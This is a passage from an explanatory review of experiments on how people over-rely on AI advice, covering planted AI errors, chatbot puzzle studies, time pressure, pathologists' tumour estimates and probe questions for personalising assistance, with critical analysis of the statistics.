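The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of failures had a clearer but still modest effect. For someone indifferent to risk, bids of $0.27 and $0.21 imply a 54% and 42% chance of success, although the tool had just succeeded in 90% and 50% of the demonstrations, respectively. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the AI. The bids also measure whether people choose to use an AI, not whether they follow its mistakes.

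### When the errors come

Agudo and colleagues put the AI's error last, after two correct assessments. This gives participants some reason to trust the AI before it fails, as users of a good product would have. But every wrong assessment then comes on the third trial, when participants have had more practice and may be more tired. Liu and colleagues instead randomised the order and balanced it across participants, so that practice and tiredness affected good and bad suggestions equally. With this approach, though, one person may see the AI fail immediately and another only after five good suggestions, which could change how they treat later suggestions.

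*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effect of seeing an error can fade quickly. Thirty-six people completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a bug that made the automatic checks fail, and in two others it had a hidden bug that the checks missed. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

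Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the true drop could be much smaller. But if people do become less watchful this quickly, the spacing of errors matters as well as their number. At an error rate of 40%, participants rarely go more than a few trials without another chance to notice that the AI is unreliable.

### How wrong the answer is

Participants must be able to detect the error, since otherwise following the advice is sensible, but almost everyone rejects an error that is too obvious. The difficulty that experimenters choose between these extremes affects how much overreliance they measure. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of hidden bugs that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so choosing different bugs could have produced very different rates of overreliance.

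Larger errors are easier to notice, but people do not always act on them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately altered some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the errors when a rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. Yet they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases after an altered AI rating and in 17% after a correct one. Asking the experts only whether they agreed with the AI would have made them seem much better at handling its errors than their final ratings suggest.

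How often people catch a wrong recommendation also depends on the kind of error. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays. They overlooked the automation's misses, where it failed to report something, about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Matzen and colleagues found a similar gap. On the images the AI got wrong, participants answered 64% to 78% correctly when all of its errors were false alarms, compared with 37% to 48% when all were misses. Participants could check a false alarm by glancing at the AI's box, but they had to search the whole image to find a T it had missed.

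Wrong recommendations can also vary in severity. In each of Liu and colleagues' trials, one coffee machine was best, two were mediocre and one was worst. The AI suggested the best machine five times out of eight, a mediocre one twice and the worst once. They describe this AI as 75% accurate because they count a mediocre suggestion as half correct, although it suggested the best machine only 62.5% of the time. Accepting a suggestion of either a mediocre machine or the worst one counts as overreliance, so a participant who loses ten seconds in a queue can get the same score as one who loses much more.

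### Explanations and warnings

Liu and colleagues gave no explanations with the recommendations, to isolate the effect of the display. Experimenters who do include explanations have to invent a justification for each false answer. Participants can catch the error if the reasoning has a visible flaw, but a fluent argument may persuade them. They can also pick out errors by style if the false explanations are shorter or less confident than the correct ones. Making all the explanations equally confident prevents this, but it also removes a clue participants might have had from a real model, which might have hedged when it was unsure.

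Few experiments include enough wrong recommendations to measure the effect of explanations well. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), an aid that recommended steering manoeuvres gave each participant eight wrong recommendations. Participants followed 60.6% of these when they had information about how the aid worked and 51.3% when they did not. With only 56 participants, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

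Few participants start out thinking AI is infallible. In the survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Most people therefore learn little from a general reminder that the AI may be wrong.

More specific instructions can change the results. Matzen and colleagues asked some participants to classify all images accurately whether or not the AI was right, and others to watch for the AI's errors. Averaged over three levels of AI accuracy, the second group answered correctly on about 59% of the AI's false alarms and 37% of its misses, compared with 43% and 26% in the first group. An experimenter can thus reduce overreliance considerably by adding a sentence to the instructions, but people may not receive a similar instruction at work.

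Telling participants how accurate the AI is would give them all the same information, but it may be unrealistic. Agudo and colleagues withheld the AI's accuracy because government officials who use such systems are usually not told it.

### Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, adapted this method to chatbots in three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans. Each participant answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is five.

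Most participants could ask a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o for help. On each puzzle, a hidden prompt, chosen at random, instructed it to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chatbot's advice or never open the chat.

Study 1 was a laboratory experiment with 359 people. Participants without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with one answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right (a gain of 25 percentage points) and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong (a loss of 14.3 points, given as 15 in the abstract). Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

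Participants opened the chat on a little over half of the trials. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all three studies, participants who consulted the chat followed 73.2% of its wrong answers.

These rates are not comparable with rates from experiments where everyone sees the advice. Shaw and Nave randomised what the chatbot would say, but participants decided whether to ask. Those who asked may have been less sure of the answer or more trusting of AI, and in Study 2 the people who used the chat at least twice reported more trust in AI than the others. Comparing accuracy is safer because it includes everyone in each randomly assigned condition, whether or not they opened the chat. But it mixes people who read the wrong answer with people who never saw it.

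If an unopened chat had no effect, the whole loss of 14.3 points came from the 52.8% of trials on which participants consulted a faulty chatbot, so their accuracy on those trials must have fallen by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). They followed the wrong answer on 79.8% of those trials, but they would have answered correctly without the chatbot in only about a third of these cases. In the rest, they would probably have been wrong anyway, often with the same tempting answer, so the 79.8% greatly overstates the chatbot's influence.

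About half of the 485 participants in Study 2 had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy on a puzzle attempted without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%, but participants who opened the chat followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). The pooled analysis in the same paper implies a rate of 80% under time pressure, so the limit's effect on overreliance remains unclear.

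Study 3 had 450 participants. One group received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The other group received neither bonuses nor feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the AI was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
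| Followed the wrong answer after opening the chat | 80.0% | 57.7% |

Participants with bonuses and feedback rejected wrong answers about twice as often. Because they received both, the experiment cannot show which made the difference.

By another measure, there was no sign that bonuses and feedback reduced the harm from bad advice. A faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 12 points in the group without them and by 19 points in the group with them. The difference could be due to chance, since each person answered only one puzzle without AI, but it makes sense that bad advice can lower accuracy more among people who know more correct answers.

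### Deception, consent and debriefing

Planting errors usually involves some deception, though its extent varies. Liu and colleagues did not disclose the AI's accuracy. Matzen and colleagues warned participants that the boxes might not always be right, but falsely said that a machine learning algorithm had produced them. Shaw and Nave used a real chatbot but concealed the prompts that made it give wrong answers.

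The main argument for deception is that participants who knew the experimenter had planted errors would look for them, which would ruin the measurement. Even a mild instruction to watch for errors changed behaviour in Matzen and colleagues' experiments. The harm is also small in a laboratory, where someone who trusts a faulty chatbot gets a puzzle wrong and perhaps loses a $0.20 bonus.

Critics can reply that people cannot properly consent to something the researcher hides from them. Deception may also spoil later research. Matzen and colleagues recruited workers who had completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks, and people with that much experience may have learned to suspect that the AI in a study is fake. Participants could also leave with a false impression. Someone who has watched a chatbot fail on half of a set of simple puzzles may trust real chatbots too little. The bids in Anthis and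 colleagues' experiment suggest that even a few failures make people less willing to use an AI.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. Shaw and Nave and Anthis and colleagues obtained informed consent and debriefed participants. A useful debriefing would identify the wrong advice, give the correct answers and explain that the error rate was artificial.

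Researchers can avoid some of the deception by showing a real model's recorded errors and truthfully stating their source. Participants may still overestimate how often the model fails, unless the researchers also tell them that the study includes extra errors. A consent form can warn that some details will remain secret until the end, so that people can decline to take part without being told what the study measures. These safeguards are much less adequate for errors planted in live work, where a wrong recommendation could harm a patient before anyone explains that it was deliberate.

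## What happens when people solve logic puzzles with AI advice under time pressure?

Checking advice takes time, so people in a hurry may follow mistakes that they would otherwise catch. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments that tested this. The researchers were interested in settings such as emergency rooms, where doctors have to be both fast and accurate, but they needed a task that anyone could learn in a few minutes, so they asked participants to prescribe medicines to fictional aliens.

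### The alien puzzle

Each alien has a list of observed symptoms and a "treatment plan", a set of rules that applies only to that alien. Some rules state which symptoms a medicine requires. Others state that certain symptoms produce an intermediate symptom, which can help meet a medicine's requirements. The participant must choose one of five medicines without assuming any symptom that the alien lacks. Two of the five are valid, and the better one uses more of the observed symptoms.

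In the paper's example, the alien has thirst, vomiting, bloating, migraine and brain fog. Brain fog alone is enough to produce two intermediate symptoms, broken bones and low blood pressure. The plan also has a rule for a fast heart rate, but this requires slurred speech, seizures or sleepiness, and the alien has none of these. That leaves the five medicines:

| Medicine | Requirements | Observed symptoms used |
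|---|---|---|
| Tranquilizers | Migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure | 4 |
| Vitamins | Thirst, plus broken bones or seizures, plus vomiting or aching joints | 3 |
| Stimulants | Shortness of breath, sleepiness or aching joints | Not valid |
| Antibiotics | Shortness of breath, aching joints, jaundice or confusion | Not valid |
| Laxatives | Neck pain, rash or jaundice, plus slurred speech or rash | Not valid |

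Tranquilizers use migraine, thirst, bloating and brain fog (through low blood pressure). Vitamins use thirst, vomiting and brain fog (through broken bones). Tranquilizers are therefore the best answer and score 1 point. Vitamins score 0.5, and the other three medicines score 0.

A simulated AI recommends a medicine and names an intermediate symptom that leads to it. In the example, it recommends tranquilizers because the alien has low blood pressure. Participants can catch a bad recommendation by checking it against the rules on the screen.

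### Copying, checking and solving

The valid but inferior medicine lets researchers distinguish people who only check the advice from people who solve the puzzle. Suppose the AI recommends vitamins. Someone who checks only that recommendation will find that the alien meets every requirement and accept the advice. To discover that tranquilizers are better, they would have to work through the other medicines too. If the AI recommends antibiotics instead, checking is enough to reject the advice.

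In the experiments, the AI recommended the best medicine on 60% of questions, the inferior one on 20% and an invalid one on 20%, so its advice scored 0.70 on average. Swaroop and colleagues define overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that match the participant's answer. Three strategies, carried out without slips, would give these results:

| Strategy | Follows inferior advice | Follows wrong advice | Overreliance | Average score |
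|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every recommendation | Always | Always | 100% | 0.70 |
| Check the advice, and solve the puzzle only if the advice is invalid | Always | Never | 50% | 0.90 |
| Solve every puzzle | Never | Never | 0% | 1.00 |

The published results combine inferior and wrong advice into one rate, so a group with 50% overreliance could consist of people who check every recommendation or of people who copy half of them without checking. These two groups would be very different in a hospital. Checking is also a defensible strategy when many patients are waiting, because it saves a lot of work and gives up only a tenth of the available points.

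### Timers and conditions

Swaroop and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no AI, AI-before (advice with the question), AI-after (advice after a first answer), or a mixed condition that randomly used one of the other three formats for each question.

Two on-screen timers created the time pressure. One counted down to the end of the session. The other counted down from a suggested 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, then continuing into negative numbers if the participant was still working. In the AI-after format, participants had another 20 seconds to reconsider. Sessions without timers were equally long, so the pressure came from seeing the timers rather than from having less time.

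The first two recommendations were always the best ones, because earlier research had found that people who see an AI fail early may come to distrust it. The researchers adjusted the later recommendations to keep the average at 0.70. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) addressed the same concern in different timed puzzles by making their simulated AI always right, so participants had no wrong advice to follow.

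Participants received feedback on practice questions but not during the main task, so they could discover the AI's errors only by checking its advice. They earned $7, and the best performer in each condition won another $3.

### The first experiment and the habits it left behind

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without timers. Half of them, chosen at random, started with timers. In the AI-before condition, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). It also rose from 37% to 42% in the AI-after condition and from 59% to 65% in the mixed condition.

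The design has a problem that these averages don't show. People who began without timers worked differently when they returned to untimed work after a timed shift. They had sped up by then, and they kept the faster pace without a timer. People who began with timers also behaved much the same after the timers disappeared.

Only a quarter of the shifts without timers came before participants had been exposed to timers. If the habit persisted completely, the experiment would detect only about a quarter of the true effect, so a real difference of 20 points would appear as about five. This calculation is rough, but it shows why the first experiment isn't good evidence that time pressure makes no difference.

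People may also have sped up because they had more practice by the third shift, but the second experiment makes this less likely. Its participants without timers also had 20 minutes of practice, yet they averaged 76 seconds per question with AI-before advice, compared with 48 seconds in the first experiment's shifts without timers. With timers, the averages in the two experiments were almost identical, at 41 and 39 seconds. People who had experienced timers seem to have learned to work faster and continued to do so without them.

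A study that puts the same people through both conditions needs fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison, but it works only if the first condition doesn't affect how people behave in the second. Outside the laboratory, people who learn to accept advice quickly during a few rushed shifts may continue to do so when they have time to check, although Swaroop and colleagues followed people for only 20 minutes.

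### The second experiment

For the second experiment, 316 new participants worked for a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or without them.

| Condition | Average score, no timers → timers | Seconds per question, no timers → timers | Overreliance, no timers → timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI-before | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| AI-after | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
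| Mixed | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

With AI-before advice, the timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). The standard errors in the paper imply a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 29 points, so the increase is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. The timers also sped participants up more than necessary, to an average of 41 seconds when the suggested time was 60. This looks more like a change of strategy than like people running out of time.

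Accuracy hardly changed, partly because only 40% of the AI's recommendations were inferior or wrong. Following another 18% of those adds only about seven bad answers per 100 questions. Each bad answer loses half a point if the AI's medicine was inferior and a full point if it was wrong, assuming the person would otherwise have found the best one. The average score per question should therefore fall by 0.04 to 0.07, less whatever people gained by following more of the good advice. It fell by 0.03, which could be due to chance.

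In return for that small loss, people worked almost twice as fast. At 41 seconds per alien, a participant can treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score roughly 22 points. At 76 seconds, a participant can treat about 16 and score about 12 points. By this estimate, the participants who overrelied more did much better, and nobody told them to prefer one perfect answer to two good ones. But this scoring lets participants make up for any mistake by treating more aliens. A doctor can't make up for giving one patient the wrong drug by seeing the next patient sooner, so trading accuracy for speed could be a bad choice in an emergency room.

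Timers lowered scores most for people without AI, from 0.66 to 0.51. AI-before advice therefore raised scores by 0.11 points per question without timers and 0.23 with them. This doubling is uncertain because the degrees of freedom in the paper's tests imply that only about 40 people worked without AI, but a study of a very different task found a similar pattern. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read conflicting documents and write an essay justifying a decision. Access to a chatbot from the start improved the essays of people who had 10 minutes and worsened those of people who had 30. The study measured essay quality, not whether people followed wrong advice, so it supports the finding that AI helps more under time pressure but not the finding about overreliance.

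### Does answering first protect people in a hurry?

With timers, participants in the AI-after condition overrelied less than those in AI-before (44% against 59%, p = 0.04) but took longer (55 seconds against 41, p = 0.02). Without timers, neither difference was statistically significant. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that time pressure changes how the formats compare, making AI-before the faster option at similar accuracy.

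A significant increase in overreliance in one format but not the other doesn't show that time pressure affected the two formats differently. Overreliance rose by 18 points with AI-before and 8 points with AI-after, and the 10-point gap between these increases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −7 to 27, calculated from the paper's standard errors. Time pressure may therefore have increased overreliance by the same amount in both formats.

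A designer could still reasonably choose AI-after for people in a hurry, because the 15-point difference under time pressure comes from a direct comparison of randomly assigned groups. But that difference doesn't show that the format protects people from the effects of time pressure.

### The scarcity effect

The mixed condition tested whether people rely more on advice when they see it less often. Noti and Chen reported this effect in 2022, in a study where people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and Swaroop and colleagues call it the scarcity effect. It matters for systems that show advice only when the person seems likely to need it, because showing advice less often might make people less critical of it.

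Participants in the mixed condition saw AI-before advice on about a third of the questions. Without timers, they overrelied on it significantly more than participants who saw it on every question (p = 0.001). They also answered those questions somewhat faster (60 seconds versus 76). With timers, the researchers found no significant difference in overreliance. They suggest that time pressure had already raised overreliance and that seeing the advice less often did not raise it further.

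Another explanation for the effect is that people in the mixed condition had less chance to learn that the AI was unreliable. At the average speed without timers, they would see about four inferior or wrong recommendations in a session, counting both formats, compared with six for someone who received advice every time. Only about two of these four would be in the AI-before format, so each person's rate for that format is based on very few cases.

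The mixed condition was also the least consistent across the two experiments. With timers, its participants overrelied on 65% of bad recommendations in the first experiment and 44% in the second, while the AI-before rate was similar in both (56% and 59%). These figures combine both advice formats, so they aren't a direct test of the scarcity effect. But they are a reason not to conclude much from the absence of that effect under time pressure in a single experiment.

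### Who took part, and what they would have answered alone

In the second experiment, 75 of the 403 people recruited failed the practice questions and never reached the main task, as did 44 of 207 in the first. Participants had two attempts at a set of three puzzles, so those who remained could do the task. The practice came before anyone saw a timer, so these exclusions don't undermine the comparison between timers and no timers, but they do affect the rates of following bad advice. People who struggle with the puzzles have more reason to follow the AI and are less able to catch its errors. If the 75 had continued and followed 80% of the bad advice under time pressure, the AI-before rate would have been about 63% instead of 59%.

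The researchers removed 12 more people after the main task, either for answering at least three questions in under three seconds each or for taking far longer on one question than on the rest. Removing careless participants is normal, but someone who clicks the AI's answer within three seconds is also a clear case of overreliance. Twelve people are too few to change the main result much.

A more serious problem is that the overreliance rate includes people who would have chosen the AI's medicine anyway. Someone working alone may come across vitamins first, see that they are valid, and stop. The fall in unaided scores suggests that people probably do this more often in a hurry. Suppose that, without advice, they would choose the inferior medicine on 20% of questions without a timer and 30% with one. Half of the bad recommendations are for the inferior medicine, so about five of the 18 extra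 points would reflect worse puzzle-solving rather than greater reliance on the AI.

The individual answers of the group without AI could settle this, but the published averages don't show which medicines its members chose.

### A correlation that cannot be right

Swaroop and colleagues also expected people who overrely more to answer faster. This was part of a search for stable differences between people, which continued in a 2025 follow-up. They report a negative correlation between overreliance and response time under time pressure, printed as r(136) = −0.04 with p = 0.0008. The 136 is the degrees of freedom, which for an ordinary correlation means 138 people.

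Those numbers are incompatible. The test statistic for a correlation is

t = r × √(df ÷ (1 − r²))

With r = −0.04 and 136 degrees of freedom, t is about −0.47 and p is about 0.64, which is no evidence of a relationship. A p-value of 0.0008 would require a correlation of about −0.28. The result for people without timers has the same problem, with r = −0.02 and p < 0.0001.

Other results in the paper have the opposite error, a p-value too large for the reported correlation. For need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, the paper reports r(136) = −0.31 with p = 0.10, but a correlation that large would have a p-value of about 0.0002. The printed values are most likely regression slopes, whose size depends on the units of measurement and does not show whether they are significant. The paper uses logistic regression elsewhere to predict who overrelies. In such a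 regression, a slope of −0.04 per second would mean that each extra second lowers the odds of being in the more overreliant half by about 4%.

If so, faster people probably did overrely more, but the paper doesn't show how strong the relationship was. The relationship also wouldn't show that speed causes overreliance, since copying an answer is quicker than working one out. The main comparison between timers and no timers doesn't depend on this analysis.

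### When time pressure reduces reliance

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on when it occurs. The researchers gave people spatial reasoning and counting tasks in the AI-after format. They separately varied how long people had to give a first answer and how long they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion.

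The effect of shortening the first phase depended on the task. Shortening the second phase tended to make participants less likely to follow the AI. This seems to contradict the alien experiment, where timers increased reliance.

Anchoring could explain both results. People often start from the first answer they have and adjust it with effort, and time pressure may make them stop adjusting sooner. In the AI-before format that answer is the AI's, so a hurried person stays close to it, while in the AI-after format it is the person's own, which they may not have time to reconsider. Swaroop and colleagues make the first half of this argument and cite a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people given more time relied less on the AI's suggestion and more on their own knowledge.

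The account predicts that timers should reduce overreliance in the AI-after format, at least when they shorten the time for reconsidering, but in the alien experiment overreliance rose slightly. However, the timers in that experiment also shortened the time for the first answer, and people with only 60 seconds to give one may have less confidence in it. The experiment did not vary the two phases separately, so we can't tell which one mattered.

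A time limit may also make little difference to reliance. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, a 30-second limit had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong answers.

### Pathologists with a ten-second timer

Researchers have also tested time pressure on professionals. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people who routinely work with pathology samples to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Twenty-five were pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. Pathologists often make such estimates quickly by eye because counting the cells takes too long.

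In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), the participants made estimates for 20 images on their own, then did the same images again two weeks later with advice from a real AI model. About half of the model's predictions were very accurate, and many of the others had large errors. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The image blurred after three quarters of that time, but participants could still submit a late answer.

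In their main analysis, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the ground truth, because one kind of DNA test requires at least that share of tumour cells. They then counted the cases in which an expert was right alone but wrong with incorrect AI advice. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each time.

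That 7% is not comparable with the 59% in the alien experiment, because its denominator includes the images on which the AI was right. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for three of the 20 images, and the experts alone were right about two thirds of the time on those. Then only 28 of the 280 estimates could have turned from right to wrong, and the 19 that did would be 68% of them. So we can't tell from the 7% whether the experts resisted wrong advice well or badly.

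The equal counts also don't show that time pressure had no effect. Even if we ignore that the same people made many of the estimates, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points. The true rate could have risen from 7% to 11%, an increase of more than half, without the experiment detecting it.

Other measures suggest a small increase in reliance. The researchers scored reliance from 0 (no change) to 1 (full adoption of the AI's advice). They divided the distance between an expert's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. The average score rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference.

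However, this score ignores the direction of the change. An expert who first says 40%, sees advice of 60% and then says 30% has moved away from the AI's advice but still scores 0.25. Estimates made two weeks apart will differ somewhat even without advice, and hurried estimates may differ more, so the countdown could raise the score by making people less consistent. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, acknowledge that the score ignores direction. They also fitted a regression that accounts for it, in which the AI's prediction again had more weight under time pressure, though still slightly less than the experts' own first estimates. This supports a real effect but doesn't prove one, because a regression also gives less weight to first estimates when they are noisier. A group that estimated the images twice without AI would show how much of the change was ordinary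 inconsistency.

The evidence that time pressure made the mistakes more severe is weak. When wrong advice overturned a correct answer, the final estimate was off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With 19 cases in each group and widely varying errors, a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

Rosbach and colleagues separately analyzed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept advice more readily when it agrees with what a person already believes. They focused on images where the expert and the AI erred in the same direction. For each extra point between the AI's prediction and the expert's first estimate, the final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it. They interpret the lower figure as a sign that time pressure weakened confirmation bias.

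The two figures can also be read as weights of advice. Someone who moves 35% of the way towards every prediction ends up 0.65 points further from it for each extra point of initial distance, whether or not the advice agrees with their belief. For someone who moves 44% of the way, the figure is 0.56 points. The weaker confirmation bias may therefore be the same small increase in reliance, measured differently.

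The pathology results point in the same direction as those of the alien experiment but are much less certain. The pathology study also used a countdown for each specimen, whereas pathologists normally feel hurried because many specimens are waiting, as Rosbach and colleagues point out. The alien task's session timer is closer to that situation, since participants could spend longer on a difficult alien and make up the time on easier ones.

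*Offloading Score* (2026) nevertheless describes the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools as robust, citing Swaroop et al., Haduong et al. and Rosbach et al., among others. It then uses that effect to validate a new measure of reliance on AI coding tools, by comparing 20 people who had one hour for a task with 20 who had four hours. If the new measure were no higher in the one-hour group, the measure might be faulty, or the shorter deadline might not have made people rely on AI more.

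## Can a few planted errors identify people who overrely?

Group averages can hide large differences between people. When Swaroop and colleagues piloted the alien puzzle, many participants said they had either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. Software that could tell these two groups apart might give each person advice in the form that suits them best. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few planted errors are enough to tell them apart. They planted each error in what they call a probe question, an item with a known answer on which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. Planted tests already help keep staff alert in jobs such as airport baggage screening, but here the aim was to measure how much each person relies on the AI and then adapt the advice to them.

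### Two probes in six minutes

In the first experiment, 147 online participants solved alien puzzles for 20 minutes with timers on the screen. For the first ten minutes, each question came with AI-before advice, AI-after advice or no advice, chosen at random. Every fourth question, starting with the third, was a probe. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of probe, each pairing an easy or hard puzzle with AI-before or AI-after advice.

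The researchers then split the sample in half by how often people followed inferior or wrong advice, and called the half that followed it more often overreliers. Participants took about six minutes on average to reach the end of their second probe. Their answers to the two probes predicted which half they belonged to with 92% accuracy. Adding response times, overall reliance on the AI and personality scores did not improve the prediction.

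Easy probes separated the groups better than hard ones (p = 0.015). Almost anyone may follow the AI on a hard puzzle, so doing so is weak evidence that a person overrelies. Suppose the groups are equally large, and overreliers follow 90% of hard probes while everyone else follows 60%. Classifying people as overreliers if they follow a single hard probe, and as non-overreliers if they don't, would be right 65% of the time. If the rates on easy probes are 80% and 20%, the same rule applied to a single easy probe would be right 80% of the time.

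Swaroop and colleagues also expected AI-before probes to work better, because people can copy the advice immediately, but they found no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.45). Easy AI-after probes did best after two questions, so they used those in their second experiment. The 92% seems to be for this type of probe alone. If so, it comes from about 37 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 97%. Picking the best of four types after seeing the results also tends to overstate its accuracy.

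### The probes helped to determine the label

The paper's introduction describes the 92% as accuracy in predicting overreliance on later questions. But according to its methods section, the researchers labelled people by their overreliance on all questions in the first half of the session, including the two probes. People's responses to the probes therefore helped determine the labels that those responses were used to predict.

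The overlap was probably large. At the pace participants worked, the first half contained about 13 questions, including three probes. About two thirds of the other ten came with advice, and 40% of that advice was inferior or wrong, which gave each person about three more chances to overrely. So each person's label was based on roughly six answers, and the prediction used two of them.

If everyone had a 50% chance of following each piece of bad advice, nobody would be more prone to overreliance than anybody else, and no test could predict later behaviour better than a coin toss. But some people would follow four or more of the six bad recommendations by luck, and they would be more likely than others to have followed both probes. Labelling people by their two probes, and tossing a coin for those who followed only one, would therefore match the six-answer label about 66% of the time.

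Since 92% is well above 66%, participants probably did differ from one another. The overlap still makes the probes look more accurate than they would be on new questions, and it gives them an advantage over response times and personality scores, which don't help determine the label.

The earlier timed experiments offer a fairer comparison. There, Swaroop and colleagues used each person's label in the first ten minutes to predict their label in the last ten. Judging from the test statistics, the two labels agreed for about 67% to 69% of people. Both labels are noisy, so the underlying tendency may be more stable than this, but 92% is far too high an estimate of how well two probes would predict someone's label later in the session.

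### Adapting the advice

The second experiment, with 526 new participants, used the probes to decide what advice people would receive. Everyone started with random assistance. After each person's second probe, the software classified them and switched to one of four policies, chosen at random.

The adapted policy had a version for each group. Overreliers saw AI-before advice when the AI was certain and no advice when it was uncertain. Non-overreliers, who still followed some bad advice, saw AI-before advice even when the AI was uncertain. The advice came after their first answer only on easy questions where the AI was certain. Swaroop and colleagues derived these rules from the mixed condition of their earlier experiment. For each situation, they chose the format that produced the most accurate answers, or the fastest format if accuracy was similar. They reasoned that careful people can quickly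 see that a suggestion is wrong, and that checking it may already solve part of the puzzle.

The other three policies were the version meant for the opposite group, AI-before advice on every question, and continued random assistance. The table shows how far people's average scores were above or below the AI's score of about 0.70.

| Policy after the second probe | Overreliers | Non-overreliers | Everyone |
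|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to their own group | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Adapted to the opposite group | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| AI-before on every question | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Random | −0.10 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

Across all participants, the policies did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). Overreliers did better with the adapted policy than with any alternative (p ≤ 0.006 in each comparison). Non-overreliers scored lowest on average with the policy designed for them, although the differences in their scores could be due to chance.

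Overreliers could benefit without getting better at judging advice. In this experiment, the AI was "uncertain" exactly when its recommendation was wrong, and "certain" when it recommended the best medicine or the inferior one. The policy for overreliers therefore removed every wrong recommendation. Someone who copied all the advice they saw, and averaged 0.5 when they saw none, would score 0.10 higher than the AI.

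Real systems can't identify exactly which of their answers are wrong, as Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge, and if one could, there would be little reason to show those answers to anyone. If the AI's uncertainty flagged 70% of its wrong recommendations but also 20% of its best ones, the person who copies everything would gain 0.07 points per question from the wrong advice they no longer saw and lose 0.06 from the good advice they missed. Almost all of the benefit would disappear, leaving a net gain of 0.01 points per question.

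The probes may not have been needed, because a single policy for everyone might have worked at least as well as personalisation. The policy that withheld wrong advice gave overreliers +0.03 and non-overreliers +0.08. If everyone had received it, the average would have been about +0.06, slightly higher than the +0.04 from adapting to each group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but non-overreliers were also faster when the software withheld wrong advice, taking 40 seconds per question instead of 51 (p = 0.0002).

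This doesn't rule out other kinds of adaptive assistance. Harvard's engineering school describes research by Buçinca and Gajos in which software learned when to offer different forms of help. In many cases, people using it outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. But that result does not show that two probes can identify who needs which kind of help.

### What people learned in the first few minutes

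Swaroop and colleagues had not expected their policy to slow down non-overreliers. To find out why it did, they looked at how often these participants followed inferior and wrong recommendations.

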